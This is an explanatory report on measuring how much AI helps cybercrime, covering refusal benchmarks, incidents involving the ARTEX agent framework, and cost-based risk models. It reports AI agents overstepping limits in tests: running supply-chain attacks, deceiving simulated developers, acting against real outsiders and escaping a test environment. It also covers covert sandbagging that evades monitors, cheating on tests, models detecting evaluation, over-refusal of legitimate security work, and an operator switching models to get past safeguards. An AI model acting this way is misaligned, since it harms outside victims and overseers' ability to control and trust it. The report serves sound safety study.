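| Matched harmless task | Does the model have the underlying skill? | The harmless task may be easier |
| Separate scores | Did the model refuse, or try and fail? | Someone has to classify unclear answers |
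| Deployed product | What would a customer get today? | The answer varies by account and update |

Forecasts of crime need results from tests both with and without safeguards. According to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the safeguards on every system the institute had tested could still be bypassed in some way.

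### A refusal test for hacking agents

Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, set out to measure both skill and refusal. They first had to decide what an agent should refuse, which is difficult because security professionals and criminals use the same techniques. Under their framework, an agent should always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems, and should always accept obvious practice targets. For any other target, the decision depends on the context.

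The researchers tested eight models on 20 flaws in websites, with five attempts at each. They used simple practice pages to measure proficiency, the share of flaws that a model could exploit. They then displayed the same harmless pages at the web addresses of real organisations and recorded how often the model refused. The two results give a utility score, intended to show how useful the model would be to a security team:

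utility = proficiency × (1 − refusal rate)

In a more realistic test, the researchers put detailed pages with the same flaws inside copies of real organisations' websites. Here they wanted the models to refuse, because the targets appeared to belong to critical services.

| Model | Refused harmless pages | Utility | Refused realistic sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 0% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 100% | 0% | 21% |
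| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 0% | 5% or less |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 13% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 74% | 5% or less |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 2% | 5% or less |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Nemotron have almost the same utility, even though Sonnet was good at the tasks and Nemotron could rarely complete one. Sonnet refused every task, while Nemotron refused almost none. Jones and colleagues attribute Nemotron's failures mainly to difficulty working as an agent, such as using its tools incorrectly, and not to ignorance of security.

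Sonnet also refused every harmless page and none of the realistic sites, the reverse of what the researchers wanted. The requests seem to have been worded differently in the two tests, so the setting may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, a model's refusal rate on one test can be a very poor guide to its rate on another.

Models that refused a realistic site had seldom looked at it first. Only 18 of the 800 attempts ended as the researchers wanted, with the agent examining the target and then refusing. In a separate test, agents had to study real websites and plan a security assessment without attacking anything. GPT-5.2 refused 13% of the time and Nemotron 4%, while the other six models never refused. When the researchers later asked what kind of site it was, most models usually recognised that it was real, so they had often continued even when they could tell.

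These results depend on a debatable definition of harm. Jones and colleagues judge whether an agent should refuse based on the target, but a hospital may hire someone to test its website, and an agent can't reliably check whether a user has permission. Some of the compliance they criticise could therefore be legitimate work. They also tested only flaws in websites, although they acknowledge that attacks on internal systems can do more damage.

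The utility formula can also be wrong because it multiplies averages from two separate tests, which gives the right answer only if refusals are unrelated to skill. Suppose a model can solve 10 of 20 tasks and refuses 10 of the 20. The formula gives a utility of 25%. But if the model refuses the 10 tasks it can solve, its usefulness is zero, and if it refuses the 10 it can't solve, its usefulness is 50%. The attempt-times-success formula avoids this problem because its second term counts only the tasks the model attempted.

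### Thirteen sets of harmful coding requests

Tests of refusal in coding usually give a model a fixed set of requests for harmful programs. Young and Moody reviewed thirteen of these sets, published between 2023 and 2025, and concluded that refusal rates from different sets cannot be compared. On MalwareBench, 29 models refused an average of 61% of the basic requests, while 11 models refused 29% on RMCBench. Well-trained models refused nearly all direct requests on AdvBench, an older set. The requests, models and scoring all differ, so these figures do not show whether models have become better or worse at refusing.

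The refusal rate measured in a test can depend heavily on its mix of requests. In an unpublished study of 13 coding models, Young and Moody compared how often each model refused requests for harmful information and requests for working harmful code. The two rates differed by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points, depending on the model.

None of the thirteen sets reports inter-rater reliability, a measure of how closely people agree when they classify the same answers independently. Agreement matters because many answers are neither a clear refusal nor full compliance. A model might decline to write a program but explain how it would work, or write half of it and stop. If a model attempts 10% of requests and the person or program classifying the answers gets one in ten wrong, the measured attempt rate would be 18%, because a tenth of the many refusals would count as attempts.

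Some of the sets check their scoring in other ways. MalwareBench compared an automated judge with experts on 300 answers and found about 80% agreement, which leaves plenty of room for error when two models have similar scores.

The sets also cover crimes unevenly. Many include spyware, ransomware and password theft, but only two include supply-chain attacks, where an intruder tampers with software that other people rely on. Most use a single request and answer, so they may not predict how an agent behaves over hours of work. On JAWS-Bench, models produced harmful results about 1.6 times as often when they worked as agents.

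The review is more useful as a guide to the tests than as evidence about the models, because Young and Moody took no new measurements. Their counts by type of crime are approximate, since some sets have no published breakdown and Young and Moody had to assume that requests were spread evenly. They also contradict themselves at least once, stating that none of the thirteen sets restricts access but describing one, MOCHA, as a restricted release with part of the data held back. Neither problem affects their main conclusion that the refusal rates are not comparable.

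### Legitimate work that models refuse

A model that refused every question about hacking would score perfectly on a test made up only of harmful requests, but it would be useless to the people who protect computer systems. Five of the eight models that Jones and colleagues tested refused at least 85% of the harmless practice pages. Some replied that the address belonged to a real website or cited the US law against computer intrusion, although the page was only an exercise.

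Wrongful refusals can be far more common than correct ones because most people who ask about security are probably not criminals. Suppose 1 request in 100 comes from a criminal, and a safeguard stops 90% of criminal requests and 10% of legitimate ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it would stop 90 criminal ones and 990 legitimate ones, which is 11 wrongful refusals for each correct one.

For this reason, some tests also measure false refusals. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 counts how often a model declines harmless requests that resemble attacks. JailbreakBench pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on a similar subject. A developer can then see whether a new safeguard has made the model better at telling the two apart or just made it refuse more of everything.

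AI companies can also try to check who is using their models. OpenAI plans to relax some of GPT-6 Astra's restrictions for defenders through its Daybreak programme, which covers tasks such as confirming that a flaw is real and analysing harmful software. That should reduce how often the model wrongly refuses approved users. But the public model could still refuse to test a small company's website for that company if it lacks approved access, while a criminal uses an open-weight model that refuses less often.

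### How refusals affect RAND's estimate

Aguirre and colleagues report that half of RAND's AI group had a request refused, and that 40% of those people (about 16 of roughly 39) needed three or more follow-ups.

A simple formula gives an idea of how much more the same models might have helped without safeguards:

measured uplift = (1 − r) × u + r × v

The measured uplift for novices on the easiest attack chain was 18 percentage points, averaged over those who met refusals and those who didn't. If half of the novices met refusals but still got the full benefit, the uplift without safeguards would also be 18 points. If refusals eliminated the benefit for that half, it would be 36 points. If only the 20% who needed three or more follow-ups lost the benefit, it would be 22.5 points.

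These are scenarios rather than estimates, and they leave out the uncertainty caused by the trial's small size. Comparing participants who met refusals with those who didn't would not reliably show the effect of refusals either. Participants who got further may have asked riskier questions and so met more refusals, which would make refusals appear to help participants. Measuring the effect reliably would require a third group, randomly assigned to use the same models without safeguards.

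The lower, measured figure is the right one for predicting what people like these participants could do with a 2025 commercial product. It could be much too low for a stolen model or one that criminals had altered to stop it refusing.

### Deliberate underperformance and awareness of being tested

Refusals are visible, but a model might also attempt a task and do worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Its score would then understate its ability even with every safeguard switched off. In late 2025, UK AISI tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging in an auditing game, where one team hides the behaviour and another tries to find it.

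OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that detection of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is still unreliable. The company told Astra to underperform and conceal it, then had a monitoring program read the model's written reasoning. Gooding reports that the monitor caught fewer than 11% of cases on one set of tasks and none on another. When Astra had the strongest instructions to hide, part of OpenAI's production monitoring caught only 2.1% of cases on the second set. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

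These tests show that the monitors would probably miss it if Astra chose to underperform. They don't show that it would make that choice, because it was following instructions. Its failures are therefore less informative than its successes. If Astra takes control of a simulated network such as Zero Energy, it can do so, whatever it believes about the test. If it fails at Irregular's hardest challenges, it most likely can't do them, but it may also be underperforming deliberately.

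Successes can also mislead, because a model may have cheated. UK AISI found that all five leading models it examined took prohibited shortcuts in its hacking tests. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. If a model succeeded in 60 of 100 runs but cheated in 14 of those, it would have completed only 46 as the designers intended. Whether to count the other 14 depends on whether the shortcut would also work for an attacker on a real network or only exploited a mistake in the test.

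Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. The true rates of recognition could be higher, since a model may notice a test without writing it down. Apollo found little misbehaviour, but said this was not substantial evidence about how Astra would behave elsewhere, partly because Astra showed this awareness and partly because Apollo had only three days for testing.

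A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort the result in either direction. If it recognises a test of its honesty, it may behave better than usual and look safer than it is. It may also attack a simulated network more freely because it takes the targets to be fake, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. The same behaviour could still happen on a real network, though, because UK AISI has seen models wrongly conclude that a real environment was simulated and then take unauthorised actions in it.

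### Harmful acts that nobody requested

So far the question has been whether a model will commit a harmful act when asked. In 2026, agents also attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

In September, UK AISI reported on simulations that gave models a hacking task and the opportunity to go beyond it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on simulated outside software in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. The attacks included deceiving simulated software developers. UK AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers, and the tests touched no live systems.

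The set-up made such behaviour more likely than in everyday use. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the researchers gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts before each new one, so it had evidence that the obvious approaches didn't work. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

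Clear instructions made a large difference in an earlier round of UK AISI's tests, which Gooding describes. Astra pursued attacks on outside projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they prohibited it. The 12% and the later 29.2% come from different tests, and neither measures how often Astra commits crimes in general.

Skill may also explain part of the difference between the models. A model completes an unrequested attack only if it starts one and then manages to finish it, so GPT-5.5's score of zero could mean that it never tried or that it tried and failed. Skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because UK AISI found that Astra engaged in unauthorised activity more often than the two older models. But Astra was also the only one of the three that ever asked for permission.

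By contrast, in OpenAI's own simulation of 54,218 ordinary tasks from inside the company, reviewers' flags for more serious misbehaviour fell from 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 34 for Astra, whose rate was about 6 in every 10,000 tasks. OpenAI cites this as evidence that Astra is better aligned. Both findings could be right, because most office tasks give a model no reason to attack anyone, whereas UK AISI chose situations where the model was stuck. OpenAI's figure is a better guide to everyday use, but UK AISI's is more useful for judging what can happen when an agent has a difficult goal and few restrictions.

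Agents have also attacked real organisations. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed that autonomous agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal hacking tests. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three organisations' systems during tests, after a mistake left a test environment connected to the internet.

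UK AISI had its own incident in late July. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of runs is the better measure of frequency because the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute's technical paper, quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog, says that the attempts failed, that no known harm resulted, and that it is unclear how far the model realised the people were real.

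Willison found the behaviour "entirely unsurprising", because UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the classifiers. This setup explains why nothing stopped the agents, but not why they chose those targets. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the simulated networks the agents were allowed to attack and listed several systems that were off limits. The agents had been told to hack, so they did not turn to crime unprompted, but they extended the task to people outside it.

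None of these results has a human baseline. To get one, researchers would have to give professional testers the same nearly impossible task and count how many attacked an outsider to solve it. Probably very few would, because they could lose their careers or go to prison.

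## Reports of real crimes committed with AI

An incident report is a published account of a real attack or fraud, usually by an organisation that detected, investigated or suffered it. The AI systems in this section were used by people who intended the crime, unlike the agents that broke into Hugging Face from inside one of OpenAI's tests.

Each kind of author sees a different part of a crime. An AI developer can read what a customer typed and how the model responded, but it usually can't see whether the victim paid, and it loses track of anyone who switches to another company's model. Security firms can examine their customers' networks and the decoy computers they set up to attract intruders, but they rarely see the money. Companies that trace cryptocurrency can see it move, but they have to work out who sent it and why. Most of these authors also sell AI or protection against it.

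Police rely heavily on victims' reports, and victims often cannot tell whether an offender used AI. INTERPOL (2026), the international police organisation, linked AI to more than half of cybercrime in Africa in a report that draws on survey data from 36 member countries. Unless somebody examined the individual cases, a police force's survey answer is closer to an opinion than a count.

### Is fraud with AI 4.5 times as profitable?

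INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) contains the best-known figure on criminals' use of AI. It describes AI-enabled fraud as "estimated to be 4.5 times more profitable" than other fraud. INTERPOL left out the word "estimated" in its press release. TechRadar then applied the figure to criminals who use generative AI in general, in *Cybercriminals using AI for fraud are making far more profit, Interpol claims*.

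INTERPOL's source for this is a post of 13 January 2026 by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments for businesses and governments. A day later, Jacqueline Burns Koven, the company's head of cyber threat intelligence, gave a US Senate committee the underlying figures. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, 2026) compares cryptocurrency scams that had visibly paid Chinese sellers of AI tools with scams that had not. The ratios in the last column are calculated from her figures.

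| Measure | Visible payment to an AI seller | No visible payment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per scam | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median revenue per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

The 4.5 is a ratio of revenues, not profits, because Chainalysis measures what scams take in but not what they spend on staff, software and laundering. If the AI-linked scams were big operations that spent 80% of their revenue, while the others spent 40%, the profits would be $640,000 and about $431,000, a ratio of about 1.5. The profit ratio could instead be higher than 4.5 if AI had replaced expensive workers. The data also cover only scams paid in cryptocurrency, whereas INTERPOL's claim is about financial fraud as a whole.

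A bigger problem is how Chainalysis identified AI use. It counted a scam as an AI scam if it could see payments from the scam to sellers of face-swapping software, deepfakes or language models, many of whom trade on the messaging service Telegram. Burns Koven acknowledges that many scammers buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels. Those scams, and any that use free models, are therefore grouped with scams that don't use AI.

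Large scams are more likely to show a payment to an AI seller, even if AI doesn't help them. They can afford more tools, and they have more cryptocurrency accounts for Chainalysis to find. If each account had a 5% chance of showing such a payment, a scam with two known accounts would count as an AI scam about 10% of the time, and one with twenty accounts about 64% of the time.

If large scams are more likely to buy AI, that alone could produce the whole difference in earnings between scams that use AI and those that don't. Suppose there are 1,000 scams, of which 100 are large and earn $5 million each, while 900 are small and earn $500,000 each. AI has no effect on their earnings, but 60 of the large scams and 40 of the small ones buy it. The buyers average $3.2 million and the others $700,000, so scams that use AI appear to earn 4.6 times as much.

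Burns Koven also reports Chainalysis's findings that scams using phishing kits (ready-made software for building fake websites) were 688 times as effective in dollar terms as regular scams, and that those buying social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective. A kit anyone can buy is unlikely to multiply a scammer's income by 688. A much more likely explanation is that serious operations buy kits and tiny ones don't, and the same probably applies to AI tools.

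Burns Koven suggests that AI is also making the larger scams more persuasive. But dividing daily revenue by daily transfers gives about $138 per transfer for the AI-linked scams and $133 for the others. This estimate is rough because it divides a median by an average, but it doesn't indicate that victims of AI-linked scams sent more each time. The difference in revenue comes from the number of payments, which could be due to AI, more staff or both.

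Chainalysis could run a better test with data it already has. It could measure how each scam's revenue changed after its first payment to an AI seller, and compare that with the change over the same period in scams of similar size and age that never paid one. This would remove the most obvious differences in size, but it would not be conclusive, because a scam's growth might have led it to buy AI. Until somebody does this, the 4.5 figure is very weak evidence that AI made scammers successful, though it is evidence that successful scammers buy AI.

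*AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026) makes a stronger claim from the same data. It is a machine-written entry in an incident database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and it attributes $14 billion of losses to impersonation scams that used AI. In Burns Koven's testimony, $14 billion is the amount Chainalysis had traced to all cryptocurrency scams, with or without AI.

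### Three cases from before ARTEX

INTERPOL also states that AI agents can now plan and carry out entire fraud schemes autonomously, from studying the victims to writing the ransom notes. It cites Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025, which describes a data-extortion campaign run largely by one person. According to Anthropic, the offender used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threatened to publish the stolen data. The model collected login details, broke into networks, helped choose which data to take, and worked out how much to demand from each victim. "Autonomously" is too strong, because a person chose to commit the crime, set the agent to work and gave it standing instructions.

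Some of the demands exceeded $500,000, but Anthropic did not report how much anyone paid. Seventeen payments of that size would total $8.5 million, but the victims may have paid nothing. Anthropic did not name the victims either, so its account of the campaign has little outside confirmation. The account still shows one person attempting work that ransomware groups usually divide among several people.

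In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group posed as a security company doing authorised tests, used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The model's output also included login details that didn't work and public information labelled as secret.

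If people still do 10–20% of the work, the same staff could run at most five to ten times as many operations, and fewer if they have to check the model's false claims. That would be a large gain for a spy agency, but GTG-1002 is not representative of ordinary criminals, because it presumably had salaried specialists and did not need to turn the stolen data into money. Outside researchers also complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for them to check its account.

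In February 2026, Amazon's security team published a case that is closer to ordinary crime. A Russian-speaking person or small group with limited technical skill used commercial AI services to plan attacks and write tools. In just over five weeks, they broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. They relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages, and tended to move on when a target was better protected. Amazon saw signs that they were preparing to use ransomware but reported no ransom.

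Criminals have used simple programs to guess weak passwords for many years, so breaking into six hundred firewalls is a less dramatic gain for a low-skilled person than it sounds. The AI may have helped more after the break-in, when the intruder had to find a way around an unfamiliar network. Well-protected targets stopped him at that stage, much as RAND's novices could use a chatbot to get started but not to finish the harder attacks.

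### ARTEX and the people who used it

By late 2026 offenders no longer had to build such a system themselves. ARTEX is a free program that connects a language model, which the operator must supply, to hacking tools. According to *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026), a developer using the name Autumn-27 released it in July 2026 for authorised security testing. The operator types in a target and an objective, and ARTEX divides the objective into smaller tasks for several agents, which choose their next steps based on the results of earlier ones. The developer withdrew it on 8 October after reports of misuse, but copies still circulate.

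The most detailed evidence on how criminals use ARTEX comes from the security company Check Point. Its researchers found ten ARTEX installations whose operators had left their databases open to the internet, which let the researchers read the operators' instructions and the agents' messages. According to IT-Online's summary, *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026), most operators set a goal and then did little more than check progress or change priorities. In one cryptocurrency campaign, the agents worked on 292 objectives, exchanged 400,791 messages and reported 230 findings without further prompting from the operator.

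That campaign earned $0. The agents found serious flaws, but they sometimes mistook a successful reply from a website's software for proof that they had stolen cryptocurrency. The operator had automated most of the attack chain but still lacked the step that brings in money. A test that counts flaws found would have scored the campaign highly, while one that measures money taken, as SCONE-bench does, would have scored it zero.

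The ten exposed databases over-represent careless criminals, as most evidence about criminals does. More skilled operators may well have made money. Agents in some of the other installations did break into databases and cloud accounts, and Check Point could not see the results of the remaining operators.

The databases also contain limited evidence about safeguards. Check Point saw a model's safeguards interfere only when an operator was using Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and the operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models. Switching required little more than a change of settings, though the attacker may have lost some capability if the replacement was a weaker model.

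The FBI issued a warning about ARTEX on 13 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and that attackers breached South Korean financial institutions and stole personal information about some 67,000 people. The stolen data is one of the clearest confirmed gains in the 2026 cases, but the coverage gives only the number of people affected, not how much money the thieves made from it.

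Reports disagree about another of the FBI's examples, an attack on customers of the backup service ConnectWise. Infosecurity Magazine says the attack gave access to more than 2,250 customer environments. International Business Times UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks, Hospitals and Government Systems* (2026) says the number refers to attempted sign-ins, not confirmed breaches.

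The number of attempts is a particularly poor measure of AI-assisted crime because software can make so many with little effort. WOKV's *What is ARTEX and why is the AI-powered hacking tool such a threat?* describes an ARTEX attack on 327 Microsoft accounts that made more than 111,000 login attempts in a day. Microsoft saw no successful logins. By contrast, The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike counted about 140 targets breached in 11 days by Vapor Panda, a Chinese group using ARTEX. That is about 13 a day, which would be hard for a small team to sustain by hand.

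Amazon's decoy computers recorded another campaign, in which agents searched for stolen keys to commercial AI models and used them to run more searches. If it worked as described, the attackers paid nothing for the AI, which would remove one of the costs that made theft from smart contracts barely profitable in tests. But Amazon could not verify the agents' claims of success on systems it doesn't monitor. Such claims need checking because Check Point's agents reported thefts that never happened.

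It is also unclear how many criminals use ARTEX. Check Point found 1,608 live installations that anyone could reach over the internet. Kiến Thức's *Hacker dùng AI miễn phí nhắm vào ngân hàng Đông Nam Á* reports that the company Censys counted 1,465 servers in early November but estimated that they made up only about 815 separate installations, some of which may belong to legitimate researchers. The same article describes Storm-3358, a criminal group thought to operate from Cambodia, which has used ARTEX against financial institutions since October. Microsoft, which identified the group, has not published the number of successful break-ins or the losses.

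### Attacks on public institutions in late 2026

Three public institutions disclosed attacks in November 2026 that they or their political leaders connected with AI.

| Institution | What went offline | Official statement about AI | Known gain to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Several internal applications | Attackers used a publicly available AI tool | None; no known ransom demand |
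| Government of Canada | A system for export permits | Attackers appear to have used AI-enabled tools | Not disclosed |
| UK Department for Work and Pensions | Some services | The prime minister said AI tools enabled the attack | Not disclosed |

The Commission detected the attack on its systems on 22 October and confirmed it four days later. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) quotes its spokesperson calling it "an AI generated cyber campaign". He would not name the tool. An EU official linked the attack to ARTEX when speaking to Politico, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems*. The link is plausible because the EU's cybersecurity service had warned on 5 November that ARTEX was very probably behind similar activity against EU bodies, but the Commission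 has not confirmed it. The spokesperson said investigators had found no evidence of a breach affecting staff as a whole, which doesn't exclude a smaller one.

Canada's statement is more cautious. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry learned of a breach of its export-permit system on 25 November and restored the system three days later. According to KIOS's *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026), the government has not said who was responsible or whether they took anything, and did not link the activity to the attacks in Europe. In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools had enabled the attack on the pensions and welfare department. The only statement that Khaleej Times' *Canada says it was targeted by 'AI-enabled' cyberattack* (2026) attributes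 to the department itself is that a cyberattack had forced it to take services offline.

None of the three has published which actions the AI took and which people took. The disruption is also a poor measure of the attackers' success, because the Commission and Canada took systems offline themselves as a precaution. An institution that shuts down a payroll system to protect it may suffer more visible disruption than one whose data a thief quietly copied.

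On 30 November the FBI began Countershift, a 90-day campaign to help public bodies and companies defend against AI-driven cyberattacks. All 55 FBI field offices are taking part, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks* (2026). A day later the US cybersecurity agency CISA named ARTEX and four similar programs that it had seen intruders use to speed up their work. Because intruders also use these other programs, the problem is less likely to end with ARTEX. Neither announcement included a measurement of how much more crime the tools had caused.

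### A rise in break-ins after ARTEX appeared

Companies that respond to attacks provide the nearest thing to such a measurement. BolNews' *Canada says hackers using AI tools breached government networks* (2026) describes a Reuters survey of 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms. Many reported a 30% to 100% rise in breach activity from a year earlier. Kroll recorded a 72% rise, Sygnia saw three times as many attacks in October as a year before, and GuidePoint Security received five times as many emergency requests from its regular clients.

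These figures at least compare one period with another. GuidePoint's is in one way the most useful, because it covers regular clients and so doesn't simply reflect a growing business. But companies may ask for help without having been broken into. ARTEX sets off many alerts, and worried companies may have called about attacks that failed. Sygnia's and Kroll's figures could also include new customers.

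The timing fits ARTEX, which appeared in late July and spread in the following months. But more capable models also came out, attackers had other agent programs, and defenders had more reason to look for intruders once the warnings began. The firms' figures make it likely that break-ins rose in October, but they cannot show how much of the rise came from AI in general or ARTEX in particular.

Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, told Reuters that when an American company tried to pay a ransom, the gang said it was too busy and the company would have to wait. This is only an anecdote, but it is what one would expect if AI had sped up the break-ins and left people to handle the negotiations. The staffing of the scam division that Gressel and colleagues mapped also suggested a limit on how much work people could handle.

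### Why criminal forums gave a different impression

Studies of criminals' online discussions have found much less enthusiasm for AI. The security company Sophos read posts on several criminal forums in 2023 and found many users sceptical. They discussed AI far less than cryptocurrency, complained that tools sold as criminal chatbots were poor or fraudulent, and worried about leaving traces. When Sophos looked again in January 2025, a few people had begun to use AI to send spam and research victims, but the general mood had hardly changed.

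That evidence is now old. Sophos's second study came out a year and a half before ARTEX, so it provides little evidence about agents. The disappointment with chatbots is consistent with the results of RAND's trial. A search of the same forums after October 2026 would be far more informative.

Forum users are also an unrepresentative sample of criminals. Boasting and fraud are common on forums, skilled groups have little reason to discuss their methods with strangers, and forced workers in scam compounds may never see them. Many forum users had a low opinion of language models, but insiders told Gressel and colleagues that scam compounds already used the models widely.

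### What the same offender would have done without AI

To measure uplift for a real offender, researchers would need to know what the same person would have gained without AI. Incident reports show at most what the offender gained with AI, which in the South Korean theft was data on about 67,000 people. The thieves might have found the same unprotected systems with ordinary tools a week later, in which case AI saved them a week, or they might never have got in without AI, in which case the whole gain came from AI. The published accounts don't rule out either possibility.

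Some evidence suggests that AI has a smaller effect for skilled groups, mostly letting them carry out more attacks in the same time. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told ABC News, in a report carried by WOKV, that ARTEX exploits the kinds of flaws that attackers have used for years, only faster and across more targets. A competent intruder could therefore have done the same to one victim without ARTEX, but not to 140 in 11 days.

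For beginners the effect could be much greater. Meyers said that intention is now all someone with such a tool needs to succeed. The cryptocurrency campaign is a good reason to doubt this, since its operator had both the intention and the tool but made no money. Meyers may still be right about gaining access to systems.

All of these accounts omit undetected crimes, so they could understate or overstate how much AI helps criminals. A criminal who uses AI on his own hardware, against a victim who never notices, appears in no report. A criminal who spends a month with ARTEX, steals nothing and gives up usually doesn't appear either. Officials and companies may also prefer to blame AI, because falling victim to a new kind of attack is less embarrassing than leaving an old flaw unrepaired.

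Microsoft and CrowdStrike may be able to supply part of the missing comparison, because they follow the same groups for years. Storm-3358 began using ARTEX in October. If Microsoft counted the group's successful break-ins per month before and after then, and did the same for similar groups that had not adopted the tool, it would have a rough estimate of how much the tool helps real offenders. Microsoft would still need to find out what the group earned.

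## Risk models and expert estimates of AI-assisted crime

Microsoft and CrowdStrike can compare a group's record before and after it adopts a tool, but only after the crimes have happened. Developers and regulators often have to decide before then whether an AI system is safe to release, so some researchers build risk models to help them. These models combine test results, crime records and expert estimates to calculate how much harm the system could add.

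### From a test score to a loss in dollars

A basic risk model multiplies four numbers:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 ransomware attackers each make 20 attempts a year, that 2% of attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim $100,000. The expected harm is $20 million a year. An AI system that doubled the success rate would raise the annual harm to $40 million. If the system also let each attacker make five times as many attempts, the harm would reach $200 million.

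A hacking test score is evidence about only one of these numbers, the chance of success, and only for the steps the test covers. Two systems with the same score could therefore cause very different amounts of harm if one was much cheaper to run. A system with a higher score might also cause no additional harm, for example if ransomware gangs already had more victims than their negotiators could handle.

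The chance of success is itself a product, because an attacker has to complete every step in the attack chain. Suppose an attack has three steps, and an attacker who reaches them succeeds 90%, 80% and 10% of the time:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 7.2%

An AI system that made the first step certain would raise the overall chance only from 7.2% to 8%. Raising the last step from 10% to 30% would triple the overall chance to 21.6%. Part of the difference comes from the larger improvement, but adding just 10 points to the last step, the same gain as in the first, would still double the overall chance to 14.4%, because the last step is the bottleneck. A developer who tested only the first step could easily overestimate the danger from its perfect score, or underestimate it from a mediocre 30% if they tested only the last.

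### Google DeepMind's search for expensive steps

A step in an attack can also be a bottleneck because it is expensive. Rodriguez and colleagues looked for such steps because they expect AI to do the most damage by making them cheap. They compare their method to measuring inflation, with researchers tracking the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks as AI improves.

To choose typical attack chains, the researchers analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat analysts had recorded in over 20 countries. Many of these were small requests for help, such as researching a published flaw or making a fraudulent business email more persuasive, so the figure is not a count of successful attacks. The researchers settled on seven chains: phishing, malicious software, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, two kinds of attack on websites, and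 attacks through previously unknown flaws.

Ten security experts at Google then estimated what it would cost to repeat 13 famous attacks without AI, including the WannaCry outbreak of 2017 and the theft of data from the retailer Target in 2013. They assumed a Google security expert of median skill would do the work. The researchers called a stage of an attack a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

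| Stage | Attacks where it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the malicious software | 9 | 36% |
| Gathering information | 7 | 19% |
| Achieving the final objective | 5 | 18% |
| Exploiting the flaw | 4 | 10% |
| Delivering the attack | 4 | 8% |
| Controlling the hijacked machines | 3 | 6% |
| Installing the software | 2 | 3% |

If AI made the most expensive stage free, the average attack on this list would still cost 64% of what it did before. If gathering information also became free, about 45% of the cost would remain, so costs would collapse only if AI helped at nearly every stage. But cost shares understate the effect on someone who lacks the skill for one stage and can't afford to hire anyone who has it, because help with that stage could let them carry out an attack they otherwise couldn't.

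The estimates are a rough guide to ordinary crime at best. The researchers chose attacks with exceptional consequences, many of them carried out by states. They converted days of work into dollars using a $500,000 salary, which few criminals earn. They also gave the experts detailed descriptions of what the original attackers had done, so the estimates probably leave out much of the effort of working out what to do.

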